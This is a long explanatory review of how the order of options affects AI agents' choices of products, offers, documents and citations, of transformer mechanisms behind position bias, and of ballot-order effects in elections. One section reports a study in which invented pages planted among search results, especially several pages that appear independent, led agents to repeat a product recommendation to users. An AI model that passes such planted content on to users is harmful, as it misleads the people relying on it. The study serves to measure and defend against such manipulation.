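In ACES, an agent sees all eight products at once. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the agent two product pages, open in separate browser tabs. The agent reads the pages as text, can scroll and switch between them, and adds the better product to the cart. The researchers used this system, called ABxLab, to test 17 models on 50 pairs of products, some with an added message such as "This product is a best seller!"

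The experiment had three versions. In the original, the two products could have somewhat different ratings and prices. For the second, the researchers chose pairs with equal ratings, and for the third they also made the prices equal. The table shows the first-slot gap for six of the models, where "first" means the page the agent viewed first. A negative number means the agent preferred the product it viewed second.

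| Model | Ratings and prices can differ | Equal ratings | Equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9 | −38 | −24 |
| GPT-4.1 | +8 | −6 | −14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −14 | −22 | −51 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +89 | +92 | +93 |
| GPT-5 | +17 | −2 | −5 |
| o3 | +13 | −1 | −4 |

In the original version, only four of the 17 models had a gap clearly different from zero. When ratings and prices were equal, 13 did, and 12 of those preferred the product they viewed second. The other, GPT-4.1 Nano, almost always chose the first, whatever the ratings and prices.

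Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured the top row in ACES. Here, with equal ratings and prices, all three favoured the second product. So a model that favours the top of a results page doesn't necessarily favour the first page it opens. The difference might arise because an agent that opens pages in turn has read the second one most recently, but neither experiment tested this.

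The results also fit the idea that many agents use order to settle close choices. OpenAI's o4-mini favoured the higher-rated product by 81 points. When ratings were equal, it favoured the cheaper product by 56 points. When prices were equal too, it favoured the second product by 16 points. Cherep and colleagues suggest that agents rely on the most important difference they can find and turn to the next one only when the products are equal on the first.

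In a follow-up with a wider range of prices, agents responded to small price differences, but much larger ones didn't produce a correspondingly larger response. The agents seemed to respond more to which product was cheaper than to how much cheaper it was. If so, the effect of position can't be expressed as a single percentage change in price. A small discount might be enough to offset it, even when a formula that assumes a steady response to price would suggest that only a large one could.

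GPT-5 and o3 had no clear preference for either page once the ratings matched. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Reasoning alone doesn't seem to prevent the effect, though, since Gemini 2.5 Pro is also a reasoning model and had a gap of −47 points when both ratings and prices matched.

The researchers also asked 30 people to make the original choices between two products, in which ratings and prices could differ. People chose the first product slightly more often, by 4 points, but this could be due to chance. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, however, where participants chose from 48 songs, people favoured the early positions far more than most models did. The length of the list may explain the different results, because a long list takes a person effort to get through, while a model receives the whole list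 at once.

### The first offer to arrive

Some agents may buy by negotiating with businesses instead of choosing from a page. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft to study this in *Magentic Marketplace*. Some agents represented customers looking for Mexican food or home contractors, and others represented the businesses. A customer's agent could search for businesses, message them, receive offers and pay for one. Its instructions were to meet all the customer's requirements at the lowest price.

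The researchers first tested whether a business's place in the search results mattered by giving the agents three identical businesses and changing only their order. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the business in each place about equally often. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose the third one 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors.

The order in which offers arrived had a much stronger effect than place on the page. Across the models, agents accepted the first offer in 60% to 100% of cases and rarely accepted the third. In some tests, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time. GPT-4.1 favoured the first offer least, but even in its most balanced result it accepted the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%.

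Accepting an early offer is different from favouring a place in a list. An agent choosing from a list already has every option in front of it, but when offers arrive over time, it also has to decide whether to wait. If it pays for the first offer straight away, it may never see a better one that arrives later, much as a model never sees a tool left out of the search results.

Stopping early can be sensible if waiting has serious drawbacks or the first offer is clearly good enough. Economists use the term "satisficing" for taking an option that meets the requirements without looking for the best one. Bansal and colleagues think the agents were doing this. But their instructions were to find the lowest price, which agents can't do reliably without comparing offers.

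The results don't show how much of the effect comes from stopping early and how much from preferring the first offer even after seeing several. To separate the two, researchers could hold back the offers until all have arrived, then show them to the agent together in random order. If the preference for the earliest offer disappeared, it would have come from stopping early.

Agents' tendency to accept the first offer might explain why position in the search results seemed not to matter. If an agent messages all three identical businesses and buys from whichever replies first, and reply times are unrelated to search order, each position will get about a third of the sales. This would happen even if the agent would have favoured the top result when choosing directly from the list, so the even split is weaker evidence against position effects than it appears.

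In other markets, the two effects could reinforce each other. An agent that contacts businesses in list order reaches the top ones first, so they're more likely to send the first offer. A business could also gain by replying faster, without improving its prices or its place in the results.

Early acceptance may also help explain why agents sometimes did worse with more choice. When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from three to 100 in the restaurant market, the total benefit to customers (the value of suitable orders minus the prices paid) fell for every model they tested. The drop was 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models still contacted only a small fraction of the businesses.

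The researchers suggest that longer lists led agents to contact more businesses that didn't suit the customer, and then to accept poor offers because those offers came early. The researchers didn't test this explanation separately from other effects of a longer list, such as more text to read.

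## Does the order of search results and retrieved documents change what an agent concludes?

Order can change what an agent concludes, especially when the agent must choose which pages to open or when its sources contradict each other. In one experiment, listing a document with the wrong answer above one with the right answer raised the rate of wrong answers by 8 to 66 percentage points in nine of ten models. In recent tests that gave a model the full text of a few short documents at once, order mostly changed accuracy by only a few percentage points.

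### Being returned, being opened and being weighed

A page's rank can affect an agent's answer in three ways. The search may return only the top results, so a low-ranked page never reaches the agent. If the page is returned, the agent may see only its title and a short extract (a snippet) and not open it. If the agent does read the page, the page's position in the model's input may change how much weight the model gives it. Only the third is strictly a position effect, because in the first two the agent never reads the page.

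Agents can miss many relevant papers because their searches never return them. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) tests whether agents can find the papers that inspired a piece of research. In about half of cases, none of the agent's searches returned the paper it needed. A retriever's 100 best matches contained 70% of these papers, and the agents found almost none of the rest, even though they could write their own follow-up searches. The agents also passed over many of the right papers among those 100 matches. One agent kept 57% of them near the top of its own ranking, and another kept 48%. The test didn't vary rank on its own, so some of these losses may have come from poor queries or poor judgement rather than from the order of results.

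Some search tools return only titles and snippets, while others return the text of each page as well. With the second kind, the agent doesn't have to choose which pages to open, so an experiment that reorders the results can detect only a change in how much weight the agent gives each page. This explains some of the disagreement between studies.

### Lost in the middle

The best-known evidence on how a passage's position affects the weight a model gives it comes from *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave models 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages. Exactly one passage contained the answer, and the others covered related subjects. They moved that passage to different places in the list and recorded how often the model answered correctly.

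Accuracy was highest when the passage containing the answer came first or last, and lowest when it was in the middle. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the drop could exceed 20%. With 20 or 30 passages, its worst result was below the 56.1% it scored from memory, with no passages. When given only the passage containing the answer, it scored 88.3%. Versions of the models that could accept longer inputs did no better on the same lists.

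Only one passage was right in these tests, so a lower score when it was in the middle means that the model failed to use the information it needed. The results don't show whether position makes a model prefer one of two equally good options, as a choice between equivalent tools would.

Later models don't always show the same curve. *HELMET* (2024), a benchmark for long inputs, extended the test to 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. Models generally did best when the information was near the end. In long inputs, they often did better with information in the middle than at the start, although some Llama 3 models still favoured the beginning. Training can also reduce the effect of position. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that missed much less of the information in the middle after being trained on questions whose answers lay in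 short segments anywhere in a long text.

The number of items matters too. *Who is in the Spotlight* (2025) reports tests of four models on text passages, charts, and pairs of images and text. With three items, 10 of the 12 combinations of model and material had their lowest accuracy when the right item was in the middle. GPT-4o, for instance, answered 73% of chart questions correctly when the right chart came first, 71% when it was in the middle, and 81% when it came last.

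As the lists of charts grew from 3 to 20, accuracy kept falling in the middle but changed little at the ends. The accuracy gap between the best and worst positions widened from 10.7 to 15.2 points for GPT-4o and from 3.2 to 13.7 for Qwen2-VL, a small open model. Some widening would happen by chance, because a longer list has more positions that could score unusually high or low, but chance wouldn't repeatedly put the low scores in the middle.

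### Why real search results dilute the effect

These experiments put one useful passage among others that don't contain the answer. A real search may return several useful passages or none, along with some that look relevant but lead the model to a wrong answer. *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) tested whether position still matters with search results like these. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program retrieves passages and adds them to the model's input before the model answers.

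In the first experiment, a controlled test like the earlier ones, Qwen 2.5 7B received one relevant passage and four that were easy to dismiss. It answered 80.8% of questions correctly when the relevant passage came first, 79.0% when it came second and 82.7% when it came last. Accuracy again followed a U-shaped curve, but the highest and lowest scores were less than four percentage points apart.

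The researchers then replaced one of the weak passages with a "hard distractor", a passage that doesn't contain the answer but is so plausible that a model given only that passage has a more than 80% chance of trying to answer from it. Accuracy fell by about 6 points on average, and fell further when the distractor was last than when it was in the middle. The positions that make a relevant passage more useful therefore also make a misleading one more harmful.

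Retrievers tend to put both relevant passages and distractors near the top. With retrievers that match passages by meaning, more than 60% of questions had at least one hard distractor among the first ten results. Retrievers that were better at finding relevant passages also returned more convincing distractors.

Finally, the researchers gave four models the top five passages from a real retrieval system and arranged them in five ways. One arrangement put the highest-ranked passages in the positions where the model had used relevant passages best. Another put them where distractors had done the least harm. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

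| Model | Retrieval order | Reversed | Random | Best places for relevant passages | Safest places for distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.5 | 71.3 | 71.0 | 71.7 | 70.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.8 | 68.0 | 66.7 | 67.3 | 66.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 69.6 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.3 | 74.4 | 74.6 | 74.3 | 75.5 |

No arrangement differed significantly from random order. Cuconasu and colleagues suggest that moving the top results to a favoured position increases the influence of both the relevant passages and the distractors among them, so the benefits and harms cancel out.

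However, average accuracy can hide an effect of order, as can the success rates of agents that use tools. If a new order corrects five answers in a hundred but makes five others wrong, the average stays the same. These tests therefore show that reordering is a poor way to improve accuracy, but individual answers, or the sources behind them, may still depend on order.

A more direct approach is to measure how much each passage contributes to an answer. Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues did this for three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026). They gave each model ten passages, removed different combinations of them, and recorded how the probability of the original answer changed. A passage has a high weight if removing it makes the answer much less likely.

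When the passages were in retrieval order, the early ones had more weight. When the researchers shuffled them, the weight was spread evenly across the ten positions. This happened even though the prompt described the passages as ranked by relevance, which should have encouraged the models to favour the first ones. The early passages in retrieval order apparently had more weight because they were more relevant, so rank and quality were mixed up, as they are in a shop's top slot. However, the passages averaged only 50 to 90 words, so the even spread might not hold for ten full web pages.

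### When the agent decides what to open

An agent that runs its own searches must also choose which results to read. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested ten models on questions about invented people and events, such as who directed a fictional symposium in 2003. The answers couldn't have been in the models' training data, so the models had to rely on the documents.

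The first search always returned three documents, one supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral. The researchers changed only the order of the right and wrong documents. The agent saw titles and nine-word snippets, and had three tool calls in total for searching and opening documents. In a comparison without search, the model received the full text of every document that supported either answer, with either a right or a wrong one first.

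The table shows results for six of the models. The first two columns of figures give the rise in wrong answers, in percentage points, when a wrong document came first instead of a right one. The last two cover only the searches where a wrong document came first.

| Model | Rise when the agent searches | Rise with all evidence supplied | Trials in which it opened the right document | Wrong answers after opening it |
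|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.5 | 181 of 200 | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 0.0 | 193 of 200 | 69% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 7.5 | 159 of 200 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 0.0 | 58 of 200 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 0.0 | 190 of 200 | 16% |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 192 of 200 | 4% |

With search, the rise was clear in nine of the ten models. The tenth, Claude Fable 5, had too many missing responses to tell. With all the evidence supplied, only Qwen3-Next showed a clear effect.

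Claude Opus 5 usually didn't open the right document when it came second. In the 58 trials where it did open it, it never gave the wrong answer, so a lower rank seems to have mattered mainly because the model didn't read the document. MiniMax and GPT-5.6 Sol almost always opened the right document but still gave the wrong answer about two-thirds of the time, so order seems to have affected how they weighed what they had read. This comparison is only suggestive, because the agents chose when to open the document and the snippets often revealed part of the answer.

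The large order effects may come partly from a tie between documents, as they do with equivalent tools, and not only from searching. An agent with three tool calls can search once and open two documents, which leaves it with one document for each answer and little reason to prefer either. A model given all the evidence had five documents. In the example that Xiao and Yu print, three supported the right answer and two the wrong one, so a model could side with the majority. Giving the models only the two conflicting documents, in full and in both orders, would help separate the effect of the tie from the effect of searching.

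A model's willingness to decline to answer may also matter. GLM-5 declined to choose an answer in 89% of its searches and had the smallest rise in wrong answers, while GPT-5.6 Sol declined in only 8%. Declining is a reasonable response to two documents that contradict each other, and it leaves fewer answers that their order could affect.

In a longer search, early results can also affect what the agent looks for next. An agent that first finds a study supporting a claim may write similar queries, open more supporting studies and stop before it finds any opposing evidence. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the order of results changes the evidence an agent reads, using 200 questions from systematic reviews, which combine the findings of many studies. Each question had about 16 studies, and each study had a score from −1 to 1 showing which side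 it supported and how strongly.

Two open models searched for four rounds, once with the supporting studies ranked first and once with the opposing studies first. The average score of the studies they read differed by 0.24 between the two orders, about an eighth of the full range. Chance differences between runs add to this figure because it ignores the direction of the change. The figure measures the evidence the models read, not the conclusions they drew.

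### Which results agents cite

Records of ordinary searches suggest that agents strongly prefer top results. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) had an agent based on GPT-5.4 answer 129 everyday questions using live web search. Each search returned five results with their text, so the agent didn't have to open any of them. It cited 85.1% of the documents it first saw at rank 1, 66.0% at rank 2, 54.0% at rank 3, 49.8% at rank 4 and 42.8% at rank 5.

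Search engines are designed to put the best pages first, so this 42-point difference doesn't show that rank caused the citations. To test whether it did, the researchers found pairs of results from the same search that supported the same fact. They swapped the two in the recorded search, left everything else in the record unchanged and had the model write its final answer again.

In the main test of 113 pairs, the higher place raised a document's chance of being cited by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1.1 to 14.9. This effect was no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study. In a separate set of 56 pairs, the effect was zero, with an interval of −5.4 to 5.4. The swapped pairs differ from the full set of documents, so one can't simply subtract the effect of position from the overall difference in citation between ranks. But the results suggest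 that most of that difference came from the pages themselves.

Bigger moves may matter more. In the main test, swapping the first and last results changed the citation rate by 30 points, but only ten pairs were that far apart, and the nine such pairs in the separate set showed almost no effect. The outcomes are also noisy, since 15% of the model's decisions about whether to cite a document changed when it answered again from exactly the same input.

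Unlike an agent that must call one of two tools, this agent could cite both documents. Its answers typically contained 29 citations to six different documents, so there was little competition for a citation. The two documents also agreed on the fact in question, whereas those in Xiao and Yu's experiment contradicted each other. Because Selvam and Ghosh kept the searches fixed, their test couldn't detect whether early results influenced later queries.

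### Several sources that agree

Position could matter more when some of the results are false. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* with 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. They replaced some of the ten search results with invented pages that recommended a particular product or service, then counted how often the agent repeated the recommendation to the user.

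One part of the study tested Gemini-3-Flash with three invented pages placed at the top, middle or bottom of the list. When the pages appeared independent of one another, the agent repeated the recommendation in 77.3% of cases with the pages at the top, 63.6% in the middle and 76.7% at the bottom. When the pages cited one another, the figures were 69.0%, 64.3% and 65.1%. Neither set of differences was statistically significant (p = 0.27 and p = 0.89).

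The number of agreeing sources had a clearer effect than their order. The agent repeated the recommendation in 39% of cases when one invented page made it, 55% when two apparently independent pages did, and 77% when three did. Adding copies of a single source made little difference. The agent seems to have treated agreement between sources as evidence, regardless of their position in the list.

The test of position was small. There were 34 successes in 44 runs for the top position and 28 in 44 for the middle, a difference of about 14 percentage points. If the runs are treated as independent, the uncertainty in that difference is about 19 points either way, so the test could easily have missed a moderate position effect. The lower figure for the middle might reflect the old U-shaped curve or chance.

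Gemini-3-Flash was also the most easily misled of the 13 models in the main experiment. Across all types of false content, it repeated the recommendation in 31.4% of cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. A model that is harder to mislead might respond differently to position. The experiment also guaranteed that the invented pages would be among the results, usually with their text included. It therefore can't measure how much a low rank would protect users in practice by keeping such pages out of the results or keeping agents from opening them.

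### The name of the site

Search results also show which site each item comes from. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects 12 models searching the live web for products, accommodation and academic papers. Each search returned up to ten results. The researchers rotated every list and compared results from different sites in the same list position, so order couldn't influence the comparison.

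All 12 models preferred some sites to others, even when the items met the same requirements. Most favoured Booking.com, and half avoided Expedia. The researchers also compared pairs in which one item met one requirement fewer than the other, counting only the cases where the agent selected exactly one of the two. When the worse item came from a site the model preferred and the better one from a site it avoided, the agent typically chose the worse item 68% of the time. With the sites swapped, it did so 2% of the time. When the model neither preferred nor avoided either site, it did so 19% of the time.

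The site's name partly explained the models' choices. In another test, Song and colleagues swapped the sites shown for two items but kept their titles and descriptions the same, and presented each pair in both orders. Every model chose an item more often when it appeared to come from a preferred site. The increase ranged from 2.5 to 65 points, depending on the model and the type of search.

These preferences make records of live searches harder to interpret, because a model that ignores order will still often choose top results if its preferred sites tend to rank high.

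## Why do language models respond to position at all?

Language models respond to position because their design makes them process the first item in a list differently from a later one, even when the two are identical. Training can then strengthen, weaken or reverse the effect. The design does not explain why a particular model favours a particular position. Nobody has yet fully traced an agent's choice between two equivalent tools or products to its cause.

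### How order enters a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, networks that process text through a stack of layers. The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers. In every layer, it uses attention to update each token's representation with information from other tokens. It scores how relevant each visible token is, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the information from those tokens. It then adds the result to the token's existing representation through a residual connection. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's representation to predict the next token. An agent picks a tool the same way, by predicting the tool's name.

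Each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. During training, this restriction, called the causal mask, hides the tokens the model has to predict, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains. In a list of tools, the model can therefore use the first description when it processes the second, but not the other way around.

The model also uses a position encoding to account for how far apart two tokens are. One version, ALiBi, lowers the attention score by a fixed amount for each token of distance. With a penalty of 0.1 per token, a token 20 places back gets e^(−2), or about 14%, of the weight it would otherwise get, before the model rescales the weights. Another popular version, rotary position embedding (RoPE), rotates the numbers used to compute the score by an angle that grows with the token's position, so the score depends on the distance between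 the two tokens. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that RoPE can also favour nearby tokens, though much less strongly.

Suppose a list contains a weather tool, a translation tool and an exact copy of the weather tool. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat each tool as one token, and let each token divide its attention evenly among the tokens it can see, roughly as an untrained model does. After one round of averaging, leaving out the residual connection, the three tokens contain:

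- First place: 100% weather tool
- Second place: 50% weather tool, 50% translation tool
- Third place: 67% weather tool, 33% translation tool

The two weather tools started with the same representation and now have different ones, because only the copy in third place could incorporate information from the translation tool. A position encoding changes the attention weights, but it can't give the first tool information about what comes after it.

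### How the design can favour both ends

The asymmetry grows over several layers. The table continues the example and shows how much each position contributes to the last token's representation. In the bottom three rows, each token keeps half of its old representation in every layer, as a simple stand-in for the residual connection.

| Layers | First place | Second place | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|
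| One, averaging only | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two, averaging only | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Three, averaging only | 79% | 18% | 4% |
| One, keeping half | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| Two, keeping half | 32% | 24% | 44% |
| Three, keeping half | 45% | 25% | 30% |

The first token gains influence over the last because its information reaches it both directly and through the middle token, and each layer adds more of these indirect routes. The residual connection preserves the last token's own information. Together, these effects leave the middle token with the least influence after two or three layers, a pattern that resembles the U-shaped accuracy curve in *Lost in the Middle*.

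Wu and colleagues proved that in networks that use only attention, the information reaching any token comes more and more from the first token as the number of layers grows, regardless of the text's content. A penalty on attention to distant tokens works against this. With t layers and a penalty of m per token of distance, the most influential token lies about t / (eᵐ − 1) places back. For m = 0.1, that is about 95 places with 10 layers and 285 with 30, so adding layers moves the strongest influence towards the beginning. The researchers also trained small networks on lists of eight labelled items, with the right item equally likely to be in any place. The deeper networks favoured early items more.

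The first token doesn't take over completely in real models, which Wu and colleagues left as an open problem. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) addressed it by measuring how much each layer's attention adds to what the tokens already hold. The researchers compared their predictions with the measured influence of each token in ten models, using three collections of text. On average, predictions based on attention alone misplaced influence by 62% of the input's length, and predictions that assumed an equal mix of attention and existing content misplaced it by 60%. Using the measured mix reduced the error to 9%.

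The U-shape can appear before any training. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) found it in a 24-layer Qwen2 network with random weights, and removing RoPE made almost no difference. The trained version of the same network also had it. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) found that the importance of each position stayed stable across texts in four models, even when the words were scrambled.

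These studies measure how much a token influences the model's internal state or next prediction, not how often an agent picks an option. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026) found a clear mismatch between attention and choice in small open models given 80 candidate answers. Llama-3.1-8B spread its attention fairly evenly across the list, and Phi-4-mini paid more attention to later candidates, yet both mostly picked early ones.

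The theories also describe positions in the whole input, but a tool list may begin thousands of words in, which puts its first tool far from the start. When Chowdhury's input consisted of 300-token excerpts joined together, the trained model showed spikes in influence at the joins. Chowdhury argues that each segment has a smaller U-shape of its own. A tool list might behave like such a segment, but the experiment didn't include one.

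### What training adds

Much of the text that models learn from, such as news articles and ranked lists of products or search results, puts the important things first. If the first item in a list is usually the best, choosing it is a sensible guess for a model that can't tell the options apart. No study has measured how much of agents' preference for earlier options comes from this pattern in the training text, but several experiments show that training can create or redirect a position preference.

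Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, trained small models from scratch on lists of 64 items. Models trained to repeat the whole list in any order tended to start with the first items, while those trained to repeat only the last few did better on items nearer the end. Two GPT-2 models trained on both tasks developed the U-shape.

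The model's design still mattered. T5, whose encoder can look both ways along the list, was about equally likely to start anywhere when trained to repeat the whole list. An older, non-transformer type of network that reads in one direction showed primacy. Disrupting the layers where the first token attracted most of the attention removed the primacy but had no significant effect on recalling the last few items.

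The clearest evidence that training data can determine which positions a model favours comes from retrievers, the models that find documents. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) trained eight retrievers on different versions of a dataset, each with about 41,000 examples. The relevant information was at the beginning of the document in one version, in the middle in another, and at the end in a third. Despite their different designs, all eight models became best at finding information where it had appeared in their training data. Training on an even mix of positions reduced their sensitivity to position by 56% to 87%. These results concern the position of information within a document rather than a document's position in a list.

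A model's design and its training data can also combine to produce position bias. When Wu and colleagues trained small networks on lists where the right item was always first or last, the networks with a position encoding learned to favour both ends, while those with only a causal mask learned to favour only the beginning. The U-shape didn't appear when the right item was equally likely to be anywhere. This seems to conflict with Chowdhury's finding, but Wu and colleagues measured accuracy in small attention-only networks, while Chowdhury measured influence in a full transformer.

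Later stages of training could add further position preferences. Developers often train a language model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports position bias in every reward model it tested. Most favoured at least one answer position over the others, and one strongly favoured the last. A language model could learn such a preference from the reward model, but the study didn't test this.

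Blankenstein and colleagues showed that further training can change how a model chooses between equivalent tools. Training Qwen3-8B on about 3.5 million tokens filled with one provider's listing increased its bias between providers. Nobody has run the matching experiment for position, which would mean training a model on tool lists where the best tool is usually first, or usually last, and then offering it identical tools.

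### A preference for a place or for a label

Multiple-choice tests provided much of the early evidence that order affects language models. Blankenstein and colleagues cite Zheng and colleagues (2024) among those who found that models' performance varied with the position of the answer options. In these tests, the first option is usually labelled A, so a model might favour it because of its position or because the model tends to output the letter A. Researchers can separate these explanations by labelling the first option D and checking whether the model still favours the first option or switches to the one labelled A.

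*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in newer models by putting the right answer at A in every question, then at B, C and D, and comparing the scores. The answer's letter and place changed together, so the results can't separate their effects. When the models answered directly, the gap between the best and worst placement was 3.6 percentage points for GPT-5.2, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 15.3 for the small Qwen3-1.7B. Asking the models to think step by step cut the gap to 1.5 points for DeepSeek-V4 and 5.1 for Qwen3-1.7B.

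These gaps are far smaller than the 72 points Wang found for identical tools, partly because a multiple-choice question has a right answer and a choice between identical tools doesn't. A model that knows the right answer depends little on the order of the options.

Lin and colleagues came closer to separating the effect of position from the effect of labels. They numbered their candidates and ran a version with the numbers reversed, so that the first candidate no longer had the lowest number. The models still favoured early candidates, which suggests they were responding to position rather than to low numbers.

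When a model chooses among tools, the label is the tool's name. Wang swapped the names as well as the positions, so a preference for one name can't explain the 72-point gap.

### Position inside the model

In *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the team behind the 2025 theory) examined models' internal representations just before the models named a tool. They gave five open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, a list of 15 tools in five orders. For each tool and order, they averaged the representation of the input's last token over two requests that called for that tool.

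The tool's identity explained 15.0% to 17.6% of the variance in these averages, and its place in the list explained 3.3% to 3.9%. Identity explained 4.3 to 4.9 times as much as position, depending on the model. This suggests that the model still has some information about a tool's place when it is about to choose, but that information about which tool the request needs is stronger.

Each request in the test suited only one tool, and the instruction-tuned models with at least 4 billion parameters picked it nearly every time, wherever it was in the list. The test therefore resembles cases where a stated requirement determines the choice, not cases where two tools are equivalent. It doesn't show that identity matters four times as much as position in an agent's choices.

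Similar tools also have similar representations. In three models, the representations of "send_email" and "send_message" had a similarity between 0.89 and 0.98, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. When two representations are this close, even a small position component might determine which tool the model chooses.

A component's share of the variance also doesn't show whether it affects the output. The researchers tested this for identity but not for position. They added the difference between two tools' averages to a model's internal state, which switched its call to the chosen tool in 56% to 78% of pairs across eight models.

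### Why models differ and updates can reverse a preference

A model's architecture alone can explain some of the differences between models. The number of layers, the position encoding and the strength of the residual connections all affect the balance between primacy and recency. But theories that predict a pull towards the two ends don't explain why Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the second column of the ACES grid and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third. Those theories describe a single sequence of text, while the models in ACES saw a grid in a screenshot.

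Changes in position bias after an update are harder to explain by a model's structure. Allouah and colleagues found that the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash very slightly favoured the bottom row, while the official release favoured the top row. An update usually changes what a model has learned rather than its basic structure, so training is the more likely cause, although Google could have changed both.

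Li, Li and colleagues found another sign that a model's position preference isn't fixed by its design. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-5.2's gap between answer positions was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 on Chinese versions of the questions. For Qwen3-32B, it was 2.9 points in English and 29.5 in Arabic. The network is the same in every language, so the difference must come from what it has learned or from the text. A model may also be less sure of its answers in some languages, in which case position would affect more of its choices.

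Training can explain why models prefer different positions and why those preferences sometimes reverse after updates, but only because it could explain almost any pattern. Without access to the training data, outsiders can't predict which position a new model will favour. If models learned from lists that put the best item first, they would also be expected to favour the first option, but most models with a clear preference in ABxLab favoured the second of two equally rated and priced products.

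The theories also don't explain why some effects are so large. At a temperature of zero, a model always outputs the highest-scoring token, so a tiny advantage for the first tool can decide every trial. This may have enlarged the gaps in Wang's study. But Li, Qiao and Gao found similarly large gaps at the default temperature, so the advantage there can't have been tiny.

A single model's position preference can reverse. GPT-5.4-nano favoured the first tool when the listings were identical and the second when they had different numerical limits. Its design and training were the same in both cases, so its response to position must depend on what the listings contain. The causal mask might contribute, because of the two listings, only the second has tokens that can attend to both limits and so encode a comparison. No study has tested whether this makes the model favour the second tool.

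## How much does ballot order change votes, and in which elections?

Being listed first usually gains a candidate one to three percentage points of the vote. The gain is close to zero for major-party candidates in well-known general elections. It can be much larger in obscure contests, and in some judicial primaries, moving from last to first gained a candidate seven to ten points. Order tends to matter most when voters know little about the candidates and have no party labels to go by. Ballot order has decided about one in twenty of California's local contests.

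### Why ballots provide good evidence

Election officials often list candidates by party, by incumbency or in alphabetical order, so the candidate at the top may win for reasons other than position. Even alphabetical order isn't neutral. Miller and Krosnick (1998), in *The Impact of Candidate Name Order on Election Outcomes*, point out that people tend to like their own initials, and that more surnames begin with letters from the first half of the alphabet. A candidate called Adams might therefore do slightly better than one called Young wherever their names appear on the ballot.

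Some places vary the order by a fixed rule. Ohio rotates the names, moving the top name to the bottom for each new precinct (the smallest voting area) on a county's list.

Before each election, California officials draw the 26 letters of the alphabet from a container and use the order drawn to alphabetize candidates' names on the ballot. In contests for statewide offices, the names also rotate through the state's 80 Assembly districts. In local contests, every voter sees the same order.

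Such rules create natural experiments because officials vary the order for reasons unrelated to the candidates' appeal. Where names rotate, researchers can compare a candidate's share of the vote in places that list the candidate first with the share elsewhere. Where every voter sees the same order, researchers need many contests, so that strong and weak candidates appear in each position about equally often.

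Even when a lottery sets the ballot order, comparing first-listed candidates with all the others can be misleading. Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard (2025), in *Alphabet Soup*, studied 29,076 local elections in California from 1995 to 2021. First-listed candidates averaged 33% of the vote and the others 22.9%, but most of this 10-point difference arose because contests had different numbers of candidates. Suppose one contest has two candidates and another has ten, and the candidates in each contest get equal shares. The two first-listed candidates get 50% and 10%, an average of 30%. The other ten average 14%, because nine of them ran in the larger contest. The gap is 16 points even though position had no effect. When Freeder and colleagues compared contests with the same number of candidates, the first-listed advantage fell to between 1.3 and 1.5 points.

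### Ohio's rotated ballots

Miller and Krosnick analysed 118 contests from the 1992 elections in Ohio's three largest counties, which had more than 4,000 precincts in total. The contests ranged from the presidency to county judges and school boards. The researchers compared each candidate's vote share in precincts that listed the candidate first with their share in precincts that listed them last.

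Candidate order had a statistically significant effect in 57 of the 118 contests (48%), when chance alone would produce about six. Candidates listed early had the advantage in 89% of the significant results. The average gain from being listed first instead of last was 2.33 points. In two-candidate contests, the significant gains ranged from 0.79 to 5.04 points and averaged 2.74.

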